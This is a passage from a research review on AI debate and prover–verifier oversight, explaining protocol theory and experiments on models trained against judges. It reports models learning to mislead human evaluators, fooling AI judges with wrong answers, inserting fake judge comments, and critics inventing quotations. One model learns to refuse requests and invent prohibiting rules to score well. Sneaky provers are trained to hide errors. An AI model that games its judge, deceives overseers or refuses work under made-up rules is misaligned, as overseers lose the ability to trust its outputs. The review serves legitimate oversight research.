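The overall guarantee applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds. If Alice can answer all the sub-claims and nearly every question has a stable argument, she gives the right answer with probability above 1 − 4ε. That is more than 80 per cent for ε = 0.05 and more than 96 per cent for ε = 0.01. These probabilities are averages over the training questions, so Alice could still be wrong every time on some rare kind of question.

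Alice has to commit first because the proof designs Bob's strategy around hers. It starts with arbitrary probabilities and repeatedly corrects them wherever this particular Alice could tell them from the truth. The corrections use the right answers, so nobody could carry out this procedure. It proves only that a suitable Bob exists, and doesn't show whether ordinary training would find him. The computation he needs roughly quadruples with each extra sub-claim at a level.

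Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show how to make an unstable argument stable. Alice supports each basic judgement with many independent pieces of evidence and takes the majority result. But the protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent. If nine studies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, their majority is almost never wrong. If all nine use the same dataset and are wrong exactly when the dataset is faulty, the majority is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

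*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems' outputs may be more correlated than people's, because the systems share weights, data and training. According to the blog post of the same name, one reason debate may fail is that there is no good way to combine correlated evidence.

### Objecting to a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can then either pick a sub-claim to pursue or object that her argument is too sensitive. If his objection is correct, he wins the debate.

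Suppose everyone agrees to accept a scientific claim if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them are and do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers are correct and support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones, he has at least a one in four chance of finding one by picking from the 66 at random.

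If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper could overturn it. If Bob checks one of those 50 at random, he might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the flaw. To be certain, he would have to check all 50.

*Fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ, measures this difference for any rule that combines answers. A *sensitive block* is a set of Alice's answers that would reverse her conclusion if all of them changed. Bob gives each answer *i* a weight *tᵢ* of at least zero and solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem:

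minimise *t₁* + *t₂* + … + *t_q*, subject to every sensitive block having a total weight of at least 1.

The minimum is ρ. Equivalently, ρ is the largest total weight that can be given to the blocks if the blocks containing any one answer have a combined weight of at most 1.

Bob picks answer *i* with probability *tᵢ*/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the answers she got wrong form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. The values of *tᵢ* in that block sum to at least 1, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

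When 66 of 99 papers support the conclusion, each supporting paper has a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. If the share of support stays at two thirds as the literature grows, ρ approaches 4. When only 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, ρ is 50. If the conclusion needs all *q* sub-claims, ρ is *q*. The ε-robust computations that Chen and colleagues use have a ρ of at most about 1/ε, so an upper bound on ρ covers them too.

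The debaters agree on a limit for ρ at the start, and Alice loses immediately if she exceeds it. Otherwise, the debate goes through *d* levels and ends with a question for the judge. At each level, a lie leads to another lie with probability at least 1/ρ, so a single run catches a false claim with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. Repeating the protocol about ρᵈ log *n* times, where *n* is the length of the question, makes the chance of missing the lie very small.

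With ρ = 4 and five levels, ρᵈ is 4⁵ = 1,024. About 4,700 runs are enough to catch a lie with 99 per cent probability. The full tree has 99 sub-claims at every step, so it has 99⁵ end points, or about 9.5 billion. If Alice could rely on bare majorities of 50, the corresponding figure would be 50⁵, or about 312 million.

Splitting an argument more finely does not avoid the limit. Suppose a proof has 1,024 steps and all of them must be right. If Alice repeatedly divides it in half, ρ is only 2 at each level, but she needs ten levels to reach a single step. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, the search takes as much work as checking every step.

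The protocol improves on prover–estimator debate because its guarantee applies to each individual question rather than only on average, and because honesty is a dominant strategy. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every run whatever Bob does, and Bob can use the same sampling rule against any dishonest Alice. In the original protocol of Irving and colleagues, by contrast, Bob had to know which part of Alice's argument was false.

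A dominant strategy may, however, earn only slightly more reward than the alternative. In the example with 1,024, an honest Alice wins every run, but a dishonest one may win 1,023 of 1,024. Developers who reward single runs would therefore be training on a very small difference.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn human judgements only by asking for them. In a five-level argument where every step has a ρ of at least 4 and all the final questions are different, a checker needs at least 820 answers to be right at least 90 per cent of the time. This total covers Bob and the judge together, and the bound holds even if they can see the whole tree, because any plan with far fewer questions would probably miss some set of answers that could reverse the conclusion.

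The lower bound supports what Barnes and Christiano suspected about random search. To do better, a protocol would need another source of information about human judgement, or a way to use debater knowledge that these models leave out.

### A wrong verdict at the last step

These protocols limit the damage from errors in Alice's sub-claims but do much less to protect against a judge who gets the final question wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that earlier proofs treat human judgements as defining the correct answer. The table compares the assumptions.

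| Protocol | How it handles a false sub-claim | What it assumes about the judge's last verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Bob points to the false step | Answers may vary at random, but their true distribution counts as correct |
| Prover–estimator debate | Bob expresses doubt without locating it | The verdict counts as correct; a further result allows noisy answers with enough independent evidence |
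| Li and colleagues' protocol | Bob reaches one with probability at least 1/ρ per level | The verdict counts as correct |
| Human–LLM deliberation | Each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim | The verdict may be wrong, within limits that each application must supply |

The Lipschitz condition gives doubly-efficient debate some protection against a slightly biased judge. If *K* is 2 and the bias moves every answer's probability by at most 3 percentage points, the final probability moves by at most about 6. But if the judge has a blind spot, so that 90 per cent of people choose the wrong answer instead of 10 per cent, δ is 0.8 and the bound is useless. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could handle a judge who is wrong on some subset of questions. Their 2025 paper also leaves systematic human error to future work. Irving's proposal to let Bob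 overwrite some answers is one attempt to address it.

In Li and colleagues' protocol, an honest Alice may have to predict the judge's mistakes. Suppose 66 of the 99 papers support a true claim, but the judge would wrongly reject three of them. If Alice reports all 66, Bob exposes an apparent lie in 4.5 per cent of runs, so he will almost certainly find one within 100 runs. If she reports only the 63 that the judge would accept, she always wins, provided the limit on ρ is at least 4.5. The conclusion is still right, but she wins by matching the judge's verdicts instead of reporting the true count.

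Now suppose the claim is false because only 49 papers support it, and the judge would wrongly accept 17 of the others as support. Alice reports that 66 papers support it. Her argument satisfies a limit of 4, and the judge would rule for her on every paper Bob might pick. Bob cannot object, because the sensitivity test measures only how the answers combine.

With one level, the judge must be wrong about 17 of 99 papers, or 17 per cent, to accept the false conclusion. With more levels, a much smaller share is enough if the mistakes fall in the right places. In the best case for Alice, each false sub-claim she relies on needs 17 wrongly accepted parts to support it. Over five levels, she needs 17⁵ mistakes, or about 1.4 million among the 9.5 billion end points. The judge could be right about 99.985 per cent of the end points and still accept the false conclusion. The same number of mistakes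 scattered at random would almost never put 17 in one group of 99.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* counts the person's mistakes separately. In its model, one AI system defends a claim and a person checks parts of it, rejecting the claim as soon as a check fails. For instance, an organiser might check a conference schedule against a list of 20 requirements, picking one at random each time. If the schedule breaks one requirement, 59 checks miss the problem about 5 per cent of the time. But if the organiser makes a mistake in 1 per cent of checks, a perfect schedule passes all 59 only 55 per cent of the time. To accept a perfect schedule 95 per cent of the time, the organiser would have to make fewer than one mistake per 1,000 checks. This limit on mistakes has to hold after every possible conversation, because the AI system's answers can influence what the person checks next.

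Breaking an argument into small parts does not guarantee that people will judge the parts well. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could detect some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

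## What models learn when trained against a frozen judge

In most of the examples so far, the dishonest player already knew which mistakes the judge would make. A model in training has to discover them by trial and error, using only its rewards. In experiments since 2024, models have often found such mistakes even when nobody planted them.

### Human approval without better answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with a standard RLHF method. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. A separate reward model that imitated human judgements provided its rewards. The other model wrote programs and received a reward when they passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually check a program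 with two or three simple tests.

People then judged outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five freelancers judged answers to the questions, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program and the option to run the code.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
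|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models barely became more accurate. In the first row, people ended up wrong more than half the time. The question-answering model learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

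The models had trained against imitations of human judgement, not rewards from these judges, but what they learned also worked on real people. The judges had only three minutes to check a long passage, though, and might have caught more of the errors with more time.

### More acceptance, same accuracy

Training a model against an AI judge can make its answers more likely to be accepted without making them more accurate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school mathematics problems without room to reason, which kept its accuracy at about 20 per cent. The same model judged the answers without seeing the correct ones, and training favoured the answers it accepted over those it rejected. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94 per cent of answers to 1,319 test questions, up from 72 per cent, but accuracy was still 20 per cent.

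Because one model played both roles, part of this rise could have come from the judge becoming more lenient. That cannot explain all of it, since a frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more of the wrong answers, 89 per cent instead of 65, in a sample of 128 questions. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not widen, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

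Zhou also derives a limit on the gap between acceptance and accuracy. Let *A* be the share of answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge then accepts *A*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *A*)*f* of all answers. Subtracting *A* gives

gap = (1 − *A*)*f* − *Am* ≤ 1 − *A*.

At 20 per cent accuracy, the gap can be at most 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84 per cent, the limit was 16 points and the measured gap was 9. A model that is nearly always right gives the judge few wrong answers to accept, but it also needs the least oversight.

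The limit depends on current accuracy, which training can lower. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small models on similar problems against frozen judges. These are the results for the smaller model after 150 training steps.

| Judge | Answers accepted, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62%, 100% | 33%, 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
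| Qwen2.5 3B | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |

With the OLMo judge, the gap reached 98 points, more than the 67 possible at the model's starting accuracy. None of the 12 pairings of model and judge improved accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. Training on the correct answers improved the larger model by 5.4 points but did not clearly help the smaller one, so the smaller model's lack of progress under the best judge may not be due to the judge.

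The wrong solutions that the judge accepted often looked ordinary. In one, every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

Kenton and colleagues argued in their 2026 paper on debate training that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the player. Wang found that the depth of exploitation varied with the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In one comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its player began accepting wrong answers 3.5 times sooner. However, 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and because all but one of the judges were at least as large as their players, the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are much weaker than the player.

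Zhou found that the problem nearly disappeared when the judge was instructed to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge then accepted about 1 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 72 per cent when it was only told to recompute the answer. The instruction worked because the judge could solve 93 per cent of the problems itself when it had room to reason. On programming problems, the instruction backfired for a smaller judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong. This limits its use in scalable oversight, where the judge often cannot do the task.

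A model does not always find the exploit, even with identical settings. Zhou repeated the original experiment five times with a Gemma model, and only three of the runs raised acceptance without improving accuracy.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Essays have no answer key for checking a judge's scores, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as their standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its 0-to-9 scores, then trained other models against those judges. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned how from the large model's written reasoning.

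Models trained against judges that scored responses without reasoning first earned high scores from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Models trained against reasoning judges earned high scores from both their training judges and gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the training had been less successful than the scores suggested.

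Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model that learned to refuse requests, make up a rule prohibiting them, and add a note praising the refusal. gpt-oss-120b gave these responses high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, judged by GPT-4.1, the Llama model scored 89.6 per cent, while OpenAI's far more capable o3 scored 92.4. The other two models the researchers trained scored lower on the benchmark.

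A stronger judge therefore can't reliably show whether a model is exploiting a weaker one. The risk may be greater when the weaker judge learned from the stronger. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, the players' scores from that model fell in the usual way. But the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. How far an exploit carries over to other judges varies, since Arnesen and colleagues' consultant mostly learned tricks specific to its own judge.

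A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training did not predict how well models trained with that judge would do. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge and a 14-billion-parameter judge that used a written marking guide had almost the same agreement score, 89.3 and 89.7 out of 100. Yet according to gpt-oss-120b, models trained with the first kept improving, while those trained with the second got worse. A shorter training run would probably not have revealed the trick, because the sharp rise in scores from gpt-oss-120b began only after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

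### Which weakness a model finds first

Some AI judges accept answers that contain no mathematics at all, such as a stray symbol or a bare claim to be correct. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of these a model would learn to use. They reasoned that training can reinforce a trick only if the model happens to produce it and the judge then accepts it. They call the expected number of such rewards per training step the trick's *exposure*:

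exposure = answers per step × how often the model uses the trick × how often the judge accepts it.

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. A trick that appears in 2 per cent of them and works 60 per cent of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A second trick that appears in 1 per cent and works 90 per cent of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The model should learn the first trick sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

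Lyu and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters that hardly ever produced such tricks on its own, with only 19 in 174,760 answers. They therefore planted 14 kinds of trick in a short round of fine-tuning before the main training. Across 36 main runs with seven judges, the model learned to exploit the judge in 12. In all 12, the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It was also the trick the judge accepted most often in 6 of those runs, and the trick the model used most often in 2. The researchers then recorded predictions before six further runs with just two planted tricks, and all six were right.

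A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether players would exploit it. One judge was right 97.9 per cent of the time, and the model it was built from was right 93.3 per cent of the time. Yet on hard problems, players exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original model in one.

All the exploitation occurred on problems that the model usually failed. The training algorithm scales each reward by how unusual it is among eight answers to the same question. If the judge accepts a share *q* of them, an accepted answer receives a weight of

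√(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)).

At *q* = 0.2 the weight is about 1.9, and at *q* = 0.64 it is about 0.7. A successful trick therefore gets much more weight on a hard question, where few other answers are rewarded. Zhou also found the largest gaps where the model was most often wrong.

The forecast covers only the trick that takes hold first. In four runs, the judge was more vulnerable to the other planted trick, and in three of those, that other trick had taken over by step 300. Lyu and colleagues also need a list of tricks to measure, and it would be hard to list in advance all the plausible but wrong solutions that fooled the judges in Wang's experiments.

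### Adding an opponent during training

Kenton and colleagues asked whether an opponent could prevent this kind of exploitation. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics against a smaller frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself, and the trained model started slightly below that but soon overtook it. They expect adding an opponent to scale better than retraining the judge, because the judge can then draw on the trained model's own growing ability.

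In the single-player version, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. In debate, Bob criticises the solution before the judge decides. The judge's eight votes split the reward as before, with *r* for Alice and 1 − *r* for Bob. One model plays both parts with different instructions and reasons privately before each turn. Bob's critiques are limited to 50, 100 or 150 words.

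The researchers measured the judge's quality with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts *TP* right answers and *FP* wrong ones, and rejects *TN* wrong answers and *FN* right ones, then

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Kenton and colleagues use a drop in the judge's MCC during training as their sign of reward hacking. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of them along with 10 of the 25 wrong ones, which gives it an MCC of 0.58. If it later accepts 74 right solutions and 20 wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.34, although its accuracy falls only from 85 to 79 per cent.

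At its peak, the single player solved 72.6 per cent of new problems, compared with 74.7 per cent for debate and 77.3 per cent for a model rewarded for correct answers. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the single player and the model rewarded for correct answers. These results come from three single-player runs, four debate runs and only one run that rewarded correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 per cent chance that debate's peak was really higher than the single player's, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

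After the peak, the single player's rewards kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. In debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the MCC stayed steady for much longer. This difference matters more than the peaks themselves because developers without an answer key can't tell when a model has reached its peak, so they need a method whose accuracy doesn't fall if they train too long.

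Some of this stability may have come from slower training. To keep debate stable, the researchers used a quarter of the single player's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The single player therefore had more opportunity to learn by any given step, including about the judge's weaknesses.

The single player also learned to insert fake comments from the judge or from Bob. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30 per cent complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice did not insert such comments in the debates, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

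To see whether play had settled, Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different stages of training. After about 40 per cent of the run, neither improved consistently against the other, and there were no clear cycles. This suggests a stable point but does not prove it is an equilibrium, because there may be a better strategy that training never tried.

Exploits also seem to carry over to new questions more easily than skill does. When the researchers cut the training data to a fifth, rewarding correct answers produced a large gap between performance on training problems and on new ones, while the single player's gains with the judge carried over much better. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) distinguishes exploits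 tied to a particular answer, which stay within the training questions, from exploits tied to a form of answer, which spread beyond them. This fits the earlier experiments in which a faulty answer key did less damage than a single trigger word.

### A weaker judge and dishonest instructions

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The single player exploited this judge quickly. Bob's critique helped, and a rebuttal from Alice helped further, making her almost as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and a single critique. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, whose verdicts had stayed accurate without it.

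When arguing to the weakened judge, Bob made up quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem, and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics after hearing both arguments.

The researchers also instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction. Her accuracy started much lower, then recovered to about the usual peak, with or without an opponent, and she ended up solving the problems. With the weakened judge, they also told Bob to push the judge toward the wrong verdict. He kept inventing errors until the end of training and made the judge less reliable, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate.

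Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. A model can easily unlearn an instruction in a prompt if ignoring it earns more reward, and a model that acquired a dishonest aim in earlier training might behave differently.

### What the critic learns

The word limits were essential. In early experiments without them, Bob's critiques kept getting longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues say that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs. They now think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

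Even with the limits, Bob did not become an honest critic. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and another told him to present the strongest case against Alice, but both led to the same behaviour because he earned more whenever the judge rejected her answer. He often conceded early on but rarely did by the end. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning and also quibbled about the wording of the problem.

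Kenton and colleagues are fairly relaxed about this because developers would deploy only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a zealous defence lawyer, whose job is to make the best case against the solution whether or not it is sound. They are less happy with Bob's bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws. Bob also has an advantage because he can read the solution before choosing his attack, while Alice must write one that withstands any critique.

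Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a word limit that stops Bob from overwhelming the judge with text may also stop him from exposing a subtle mistake.

A further experiment suggests that honesty may be hard for a critic to learn even if developers reward it. The researchers froze Alice and trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict, so knowing the truth was evidently not enough to persuade this judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

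### Better answers from a worse judge

A concurrent experiment by another team had nearly the same design but a more troubling result. Two copies of Qwen3-30B debated solutions to easier competition problems before a small Llama judge. As in Kenton and colleagues' runs, the solutions became more accurate. But the judge rejected more and more correct ones, because the copy acting as critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic would agree that a solution looked right, then attack it in the final turn, when the other player could no longer reply.

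Answers can improve while verdicts get worse. Suppose 75 per cent of Alice's solutions are right, and the judge accepts 80 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are then correct 75 per cent of the time. If Bob learns a trick that halves both acceptance rates, to 40 and 20 per cent, only half of the verdicts are correct, which is worse than if the judge accepted everything. But a right solution still earns Alice twice as much on average as a wrong one. Because training compares her solutions with one another, she still learns to be right, though the gap in acceptance rates has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 20.

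In terms of the earlier theory, *J* has fallen from 40 to 20 points but is still positive. If Bob's trick worked much better against right solutions than against wrong ones, *J* would turn negative and cross the payoff model's threshold. The collapse in Kenton and colleagues' early runs shows that a critic can damage the answers as well as the verdicts.

This mechanism does not help anyone who wants to use the debate itself after training, because the critic has become unreliable and the judge's approval no longer indicates how good a solution is.

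Kenton and colleagues point to task difficulty as a key difference between the experiments. The other team's model already solved most of its problems and could judge them well, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why that team had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Difficulty is a plausible explanation because, when few solutions contain real errors, a critic that gets more reward for every rejection can gain more by inventing errors than by looking for real ones.

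But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Kenton and colleagues' own critic also took over on their harder problems until they restricted its length. The other team allowed critiques of up to 768 tokens, several times longer than 150 words. Its stronger judge also gave way to the harsh critiques, only more slowly. Neither team varied the difficulty of the problems while keeping the length limit fixed, so their results cannot show how much difficulty and length each contributed, though the evidence for the length limit is more direct.

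### Selection as a substitute for training

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated them by selecting among outputs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored every combination. The researchers calculated what would happen if the first player always submitted the best-scoring of *n* randomly drawn solutions. With *n* = 10, the top-scoring of the 50 solutions has an 18 per cent chance of being selected, up from 2 per cent with *n* = 1. The same method can strengthen the critic separately, by favouring the critiques that most reduce the judge's score.

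The study covered 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles, and proofs in the computer language Lean. Without a critic, stronger selection raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points but made the programming solutions more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critic without any selection largely removed this problem in programming and also helped on the proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and the puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs.

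Selecting the strongest critiques made no detectable difference overall. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, in which a frozen critic did no better than having no opponent, and they concluded that the critic must train alongside the player. But a player in training has many steps to learn what a fixed critic overlooks, and choosing the best of ten solutions applies far less pressure. Selection also treats each question separately, so it cannot find tricks that work on all of them, such as long or emphatic critiques, which did the most damage in actual training.

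A later analysis by the group suggests that much of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques, which reduces noise. Results also varied by question around the overall figure. Stronger selection of critiques did help on five of the ten programming questions, because the better critiques identified a specific input that made the program fail. On another question, even the strongest critique identified no such input, and selecting for persuasiveness made the result worse.

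## Retraining the judge: prover–verifier games and sneaky provers

The judges in the previous experiments, including the one Kenton and colleagues used, stayed frozen while the players learned the judges' weaknesses. Developers can instead retrain the judge on the players' outputs, so that a trick works only until the next update. Prover–verifier games use this approach, with the judge as the verifier.

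### Who commits first

A simplified version of an example from Anil and colleagues shows why the order of commitment matters so much in this game.

Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, and the verifier can't tell which is right without help. The prover holds a certificate that proves the right answer. It can show this certificate or send a blank page, but it can't forge a certificate for the wrong answer. Whichever answer is right, the prover tries to get the verifier to answer "yes".

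The verifier's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer, and the prover's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". We assume that the verifier gives every answer a probability of at least 1 per cent.

If the verifier commits first, it can choose to say "yes" only when it sees the "yes" certificate. The prover's best response is then to show that certificate whenever possible, and nothing it sends can help when the answer is "no". On average, the verifier scores about −0.01 and the prover about −3.3.

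If the prover commits first, the verifier adapts to its strategy. If the prover shows its "yes" certificates, the verifier learns that a blank page means "no". If the prover always sends a blank page, the verifier learns nothing and assigns each answer a probability of 50 per cent. Both players then score −1, which is much better for the prover than −3.3.

Revealing a little doesn't help the prover either. The answer is "yes" half the time, so if the verifier reads the messages correctly, its probabilities must average 50 per cent. If they are 90 per cent half the time and 10 per cent otherwise, the prover averages −1.74. A low probability reduces the logarithm more than a high one increases it, so the prover does best by revealing nothing.

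If both players choose at once, the honest arrangement and the one with only blank pages are both equilibria. Anil and colleagues prove that ordinary training avoids the bad equilibrium in this example if the prover starts by sending every message at least occasionally. The verifier learns that "yes" certificates come only with "yes" answers, and the prover then sends them more often because they work. Each training step adjusts the prover to the current verifier, without accounting for how the prover's messages will change what the verifier learns.

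It also matters when the players see the question. Anil and colleagues compare eight possible orders, which fall into four groups.

| Order | Is every sound and complete arrangement an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits before seeing the question, then the prover commits (two orders) | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both commit at once, then see the question | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
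| Prover commits, then the verifier, then both see the question | No | No | The prover reveals nothing |
| Verifier sees the question before committing (four orders) | No | No | The verifier settles on the right answer without needing a proof |

The last row is like training a new verifier for each question. That verifier can memorise the answer instead of learning to check an argument.

### Checking the proof or recognising the prover

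In another experiment, Anil and colleagues used images of red and blue squares, each containing one small plus sign. The verifier had to classify the plus as blue or red but saw only the part of the image that the prover selected. The prover learned to point to the plus when it was blue. When it was red, the prover pointed to whichever patch looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier learned to reject it.

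High accuracy in training does not prove that a verifier checks anything. It may have learned some habit of the prover's that happens to differ between true and false claims. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the trained verifier and kept training the prover against it. They also optimised individual messages to make the verifier accept. At least 99 per cent of the claims it accepted under these attacks were true. A second verifier, trained with a fully cooperative prover whose messages it never needed to check, accepted every false claim.

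Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, prove that the theory's link between equilibria and sound arrangements can break when the players have a wider choice of strategies. They restore the link by scoring the verifier on its worst-case error instead of its average error. A verifier that is always wrong on one question in 1,000 has an average error of 0.1 per cent but a worst-case error of 100 per cent. Training usually minimises the average. Hammond and Adam-Day show that this also controls the worst case if the problem is regular enough, and otherwise suggest adding an adversary to search for the questions on which the verifier does worst.

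### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used the game to keep solutions *legible*, meaning easy to check. When they trained a model only to answer school mathematics problems correctly, its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible, although the answers were still right. They found that people who had 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models.

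The researchers added about 100,000 artificial problems to a public set of school problems, then gave half of the combined set to the prover and the other half to the verifier. They knew the correct answer to every problem. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

In each round, the verifier first trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, learning to score the right ones higher. The prover, a single model told with equal probability to be helpful or sneaky, then trained against this verifier. When told to be helpful, it earned rewards for solutions that were correct and convincing, and when told to be sneaky, for solutions that were wrong and convincing.

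Each solution's reward depended on how its score compared with the average for several solutions to the same problem. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2, which average 0.5. The top solution, 2.5 above average, earns 2.5 if its correctness matches the prover's role and loses 2.5 if it doesn't. The second solution gains or loses 0.5 in the same way. Any solution that scores no better than average receives −1, whether or not its correctness matches the role.

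After each round, the researchers added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and restarted both models from their original state. The verifier was therefore a frozen judge within each round, and was trained on each weakness only after the prover had exploited it.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a more obvious reward, which worked worse. Every solution that matched the role earned its score, and every other solution received a fixed penalty. The helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Even late in training, a very small model trained to guess which role had produced a solution could do so easily. With the better reward, it guessed almost perfectly by the end of the first round but no better than chance in the last. By then the two kinds of solution looked alike, so the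 verifier had to find the errors.

### How sneaky solutions changed

Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes or irrelevant sentences. One discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" at length. Later solutions were mostly sound, with a single error. When the researchers had GPT-4 rate short portions of the solutions, the worst portion stayed bad from round to round while the average portion improved.

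OpenAI gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father is therefore 45. A sneaky solution from round 1 sets the problem up correctly but miscalculates 5 × 9 as 36. One from round 3 calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. The arithmetic in the later solution is correct, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the mistake in translating the words into numbers.

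The sneaky prover also needed more training in each round before its wrong solutions were as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones. This might have been because the two roles shared one model and interfered with each other. To check, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers with no helpful role, using three rewards: the main one, the alternative that had worked worse, and one based only on the verifier's score.

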